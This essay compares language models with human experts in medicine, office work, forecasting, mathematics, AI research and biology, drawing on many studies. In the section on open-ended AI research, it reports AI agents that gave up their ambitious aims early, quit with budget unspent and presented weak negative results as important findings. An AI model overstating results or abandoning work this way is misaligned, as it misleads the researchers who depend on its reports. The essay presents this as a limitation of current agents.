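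The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events for about 15 years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein say this is because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee decades ahead. A model that matched these experts would have been no more accurate than the newspaper readers.

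Formulas have also beaten experts in fields that are more predictable than world politics. In 1970, Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula for each clinician to predict their judgements from the 11 test scores. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used no extra information but, unlike people, they treated the same scores the same way every time. This consistency could also explain some of a language model's advantage over experts.

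Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals have it for only some of their tasks. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. A well-known review that sorted occupations by whether their experienced members performed well placed physicians in both groups. Models and experts therefore have to be compared field by field, and often task by task.

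### Diagnosing patients

The largest reported gap between a model and physicians comes from very hard cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which the participant read a short description, asked questions and ordered tests, then committed to a diagnosis. A system that made OpenAI's o3 act as a panel of physicians correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases, while 21 practising physicians from the United States and Britain averaged about 20%.

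The physicians worked without colleagues, reference books or search engines, although no hospital would expect them to diagnose such unusual cases that way. The journal also picks cases because they are unusual, so the 20% is very different from the rate at which these physicians correctly diagnose their own patients. The result does show that the system is better than an unaided generalist at diagnosing rare and confusing cases, which would include a case of Fabry disease.

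The gap was smaller for ordinary patients. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used the records of fewer than 80 patients at a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 and two senior physicians each gave diagnoses from the same written records, and two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. With only the information available when the patient arrived, o1 named the right disease or something very close in about two thirds of cases, and the physicians did so in about half. Neither o1 nor the physicians saw or examined the patients, so the comparison covers only diagnosis from written records.

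A physician also has to get the relevant facts from the patient. In a 2025 study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the British public read a description of a medical problem as if it were their own and had to decide what it might be. Language models given the descriptions directly identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who talked to the same models identified one in about a third of cases at most, no better than a group who used whatever they would normally use at home. They often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test that gives the model a complete case history cannot measure how well it gets the facts from a patient.

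Clinicians can supply some of what the model lacks. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, Korom and colleagues gave some clinicians a tool built on GPT-4o that commented on their notes during the visit. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. The study did not test the model alone.

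### Professional work and paid projects

Two tests from late 2025 seem to contradict each other about office work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn pieces of their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other members of the occupation then compared the professional's version with a model's, without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. A few months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

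If graders compared two equally good professionals and never declared a tie, each would win half the time. With ties in 10% of comparisons, each would win or tie 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was therefore fairly close to the professionals, and GPT-5.2, at 70.9%, was ahead of them on these tasks. The graders had to use judgement, and two graders comparing the same pair of documents agreed only about 71% of the time.

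The *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, tested AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

Much of the difference between the two tests' results comes from the kind of work they included. A *GDPval* task took a professional about seven hours on average and came with everything needed to do it. The freelance projects took an average of nearly 29 hours, and many called for video, sound or 3D models, which language models handle less well than text. An animation with a corrupted file is also worthless to a client even if the rest is excellent, whereas a grader may still prefer a report with a weak paragraph. Both sets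 of results predate the models of 2026, so neither measures how well current systems would do. They show that a model can match professionals on self-contained documents and still fail at nearly all of a sample of complete projects.

### Forecasting

Tetlock's later tournaments asked about events months away instead of decades, and some people turned out to be consistently good at them. He called them superforecasters. Organisers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is:

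Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of forecasts by models and people. All its questions concern events that have not yet happened when the forecasts are submitted, so a model cannot have read the answers. In 2024, when the institute first published results, superforecasters were clearly ahead of every model. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions (lower is better). By then models had overtaken the typical member of the public.

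Ignoring the adjustment, a forecaster would score 0.081 by always giving about 72% to the outcome that occurred, and 0.101 by giving it about 68%. Extrapolating the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error. Superforecasters are an unusual comparison group because organisers choose them for their record, whereas most experts who comment on politics have never had their forecasts scored.

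### Mathematics

The change has been fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath is the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which is a reason for caution about its models' scores. When Epoch AI gave easier FrontierMath problems to eight teams of mathematicians and students in 2025, the average team solved 19% in a few hours, and o4-mini solved 22%. Between them, the teams solved 35%, so the people as a group still knew more than that model.

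Problems with known answers have therefore become too easy to measure the best models, and attention has moved to unsolved problems. Companies have announced many successes on these. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom relate four complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made about these announcements in 2026. Companies report successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often leave out the cost. It is also unclear how much mathematicians steered the model and how much of the solution had already been published.

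Adamczewski and Bloom tried to remove most of these uncertainties. From the questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, Bloom picked 68 for their interest and difficulty. All were unsolved in August 2026. Each model had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It worked alone, with one attempt and $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

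The result sits among several others that include the number of problems attempted:

| System | Problems attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 selected Erdős problems | 2 | 3% |
| AlphaProof Nexus (Google DeepMind) | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 conjectures about number sequences | 44 | 9% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model | About 4,000 problems | 372, by OpenAI's count | 9% |

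The figures for AlphaProof Nexus, which checks its attempts in Lean as it works, come from the Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The problems differ greatly in difficulty, so the rows do not rank the systems.

OpenAI's claim is also less secure than the others. Only 127 of its 372 solutions came with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, and OpenAI did not disclose which problems the model had failed to solve. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the release as a mixture of solutions and partial progress. OpenAI had told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people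 should treat this as unverified until others could use the model and repeat the results. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. That is few so far, but mathematicians will need years to read the rest.

Success rates of 3% or 9% are lower than exam scores, but they are on problems that the whole profession had failed to solve over several decades. A good mathematician given three days on each of Bloom's 68 problems might well solve none. A model's score also depends on its budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* counted 17 of the 68 as solved by late October 2026, by people with or without AI. The low rates therefore show that a model working alone on a modest budget rarely solves such a problem, not that mathematicians are better at it.

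The most famous result came from a person and a model working together. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which carries information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from some well-understood cases, every number *s* for which the function equals zero should have the form:

s = ½ + ti

Here *t* is a real number and *i* is the square root of −1. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, used two separate tools to check that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and run the proof through several independent checkers.

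Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude's contributions included the right length for a chain of constructions that the argument depends on. Alpöge clearly deserves some of the credit, since he worked with Claude for months, and nobody has published a way to divide it. But it's no longer plausible that models can only do mathematics that people have already done.

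Mathematics also meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well. Its rules never change, and a proof checker gives a model immediate feedback on whether an attempt has worked. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most discoveries by AI systems so far have come in areas where people can verify results fairly quickly. Results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence of how models perform in fields where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

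### Research that no program can check

In AI research, a program can measure whether a change makes a network train faster, but not whether a question is worth asking or what evidence would answer it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an LLM agent on work that requires these judgments. They found two research teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model, extra money for experiments, and web access. The teams then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

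The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. Reviewers still confidently rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, then presented weak negative results as important findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never seriously changed their approach. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

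The agents may have given up that early because they did not know what six days of work ought to produce, though a human researcher who did the same would seem lazy. Kirgis and colleagues say the agents lacked judgement about when a problem has been adequately solved. Such judgement resembles what Collins and Thorne think scientists learn only from one another in closed groups.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, and might have disliked a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different program and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were not specific to one model or its tools. The study has no human comparison on the same task. Other researchers given six days and the same question might also have written a paper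 that the reviewers would reject. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

### The disputed enzyme system

In biology, a model's discovery can look like expert work or like a repetition of someone else's, depending on where the model got it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists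 adapted to edit genes.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he worries Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts and that its biologists could not see them.

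Nobody has produced evidence that Mestre's findings reached the model. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed as new only the pattern beside it and the idea that the two belong to one system. Mestre says his group had found that too, more than a year earlier.

If Claude found the pattern independently, Mestre's earlier discovery does not diminish Claude's skill, and the agreement would even suggest that Claude had picked out what a specialist would. If Claude learned of his findings in training, the announcement would be evidence of memory instead. An outside group could help settle this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first described the system to Claude. Anthropic has not released the exact prompts, and the group would need them because "high-level direction" from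 Anthropic's biologists might cover anything from a vague request to a strong hint.

Comparing 21 hours with four years is misleading, because Mestre's group spent its time studying the system as well as finding it, whereas Anthropic's researchers have not yet established what the system does. Claude's agents did the search quickly, and Anthropic says it would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Outside experts told reporters that the finding was interesting but preliminary, and no journal has reviewed it.

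### Skills that do not cluster as people expect

Employers and patients rely on human skills going together. If a physician can explain a rare enzyme disorder, we assume she can also read a blood test, and we are nearly always right. In 2024 Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied whether people make the same assumption about language models. They showed participants a question that a person or a model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and asked whether the same person or model would get a related question right. They collected nearly 19,000 such predictions across 79 kinds of task, according to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024). Participants predicted quite well whether people would answer correctly, but were much worse at predicting this for models.

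More capable models could make the problem worse. When a wrong answer was especially serious, very large models such as GPT-4 did worse than simpler ones, because their good answers encouraged people to rely on them for questions that the models got wrong. These models are now old, and the researchers thought that people might learn to predict models better with experience. But this finding and the trouble models had when the expected answer was missing from the options are both reasons why we learn less from a model passing a licensing exam than from a graduate passing one.

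Human expertise is uneven too, as Kahneman and Klein's example of auditors shows. But people in a profession mostly share the same strengths and weaknesses, so their colleagues can plan around them. Hospital staff know not to leave a new surgeon alone with a difficult operation. They have no comparable experience with a model that can find a rare disease in a case report but overlooks something a student would notice, and the next version of the model may have different weaknesses.

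### Conviction and calibration

An adviser's confidence is useful only if it matches his accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events he gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. People are often poorly calibrated. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's feeling of certainty is a poor guide to whether he is right, because it depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is.

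Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared the confidence of language models and economists. Since 2011, a panel of leading academic economists has voted on propositions about the economy and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gürdal and Torul put 885 of these propositions to 15 models. The models chose "Strongly Agree" in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the economists. Yet the models reported higher confidence, with an average rating of 7.47, compared with 5.78 for the economists.

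Gürdal and Torul attribute the missing "Strongly Agree" answers to post-training, which may have taught models to hedge. They did not test any base models, so this remains a guess. Their method may also have contributed, because they set each model to give its single most probable answer. A model that put a 60% probability on "Agree" and 30% on "Strongly Agree" for each of 100 propositions would answer "Agree" 100 times. This setting cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the models chose "Strongly Disagree" in 2.7% of cases, close to the economists' 3.1%.

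The best model gave the economists' most common answer on about 65% of the propositions. Grok 4.1 did so on only 45%, while rating its confidence at 8.4. Models did worst where the economists disagreed. Gürdal and Torul call these figures accuracy, but acknowledge that the most common answer may be wrong. There is also no matching figure for the economists. If 40% of the panel chose "Agree" and no other answer was as popular, the other 60% would count as inaccurate by the same measure. A model with a 65% match could therefore be closer to the consensus than many members of the panel.

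A user who relied on the models' stated confidence would trust Grok 4.1, at 8.4 out of 10, more than a Claude model at 6.5, although Grok matched the panel less often. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which developers now recommend for hard questions and which might make stated confidence more reliable. Calibration also depends on how researchers measure it. On BrainBench, they calculated confidence from the models' probabilities instead of asking for a number, and the models were right more often when they were more confident. A model may therefore contain better information about its own reliability than it gives when asked.

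### Learning from the job

A nurse who misses an infection on Monday can look for the same signs on Tuesday, but a model with fixed weights needs a note about its mistake to do the same. Notes work well for facts, such as which laboratory reports results in unusual units, but they don't convey as easily what the nurse has learned to see.

Even within one task, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made poor use of criticism. The researchers had told them to get reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding warnings to their existing findings, when they needed to design better experiments. A good researcher would have used the same information to start again. Writing proofs in Lean is easier in this respect, because the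 checker identifies the exact step that fails and the agent can replace it.

People don't always learn from experience either. An emergency physician who never hears what happened to her patients may repeat the same mistake for decades and grow more confident in it. A developer could collect the outcomes of a million cases, more than any physician could see in a lifetime, and train the next model on them. The model might then learn faster than a physician over a year, even if it learns more slowly from day to day, but only in fields where someone records how the cases turned out.

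### From equal answers to a whole job

A high score is usually evidence only that a model's answers are as good as an expert's on the questions in the test, though people often take it to mean that the model could replace the expert. The evidence that models' answers are as good as experts' is now strong for many written tasks in medicine and office work, and for much of mathematics.

Matching an expert's reliability on a whole job is harder than matching it on separate tasks, because small differences add up over many steps. An expert who is right 99% of the time and a model that is right 95% of the time score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the model would complete 20 steps without an error less than half as often as the expert. A job also includes steps that tests leave out, such as getting a patient to mention the one symptom that matters. The best evidence on complete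 jobs comes from the freelance projects and the two rejected papers, where the models did far worse than on separate tasks.

No score measures the ability to take responsibility for a case. A physician who diagnoses Fabry disease can explain her reasons to the patient, change the treatment if it fails and answer to a court if she was careless. Alpöge's proof shows that an answer can be correct well before anyone can take this kind of responsibility for it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The Lean community could vouch for the proof without him, because its checkers do not require anyone to understand the ideas, but it could not explain them. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten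 the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, and this may help the people who have to explain it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved two days after the announcement. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians can wait until someone understands the proof, but a patient with a dangerous illness can't wait that long for treatment.

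Medicine has no program that can verify a diagnosis, so hospitals that use models usually keep a physician responsible for the result. This works only if the physician can tell when the model is wrong. She will be tempted to check the answers she would expect a colleague to find difficult, but the experiment by Vafa and his co-authors suggests that the model's mistakes will often be in other answers.
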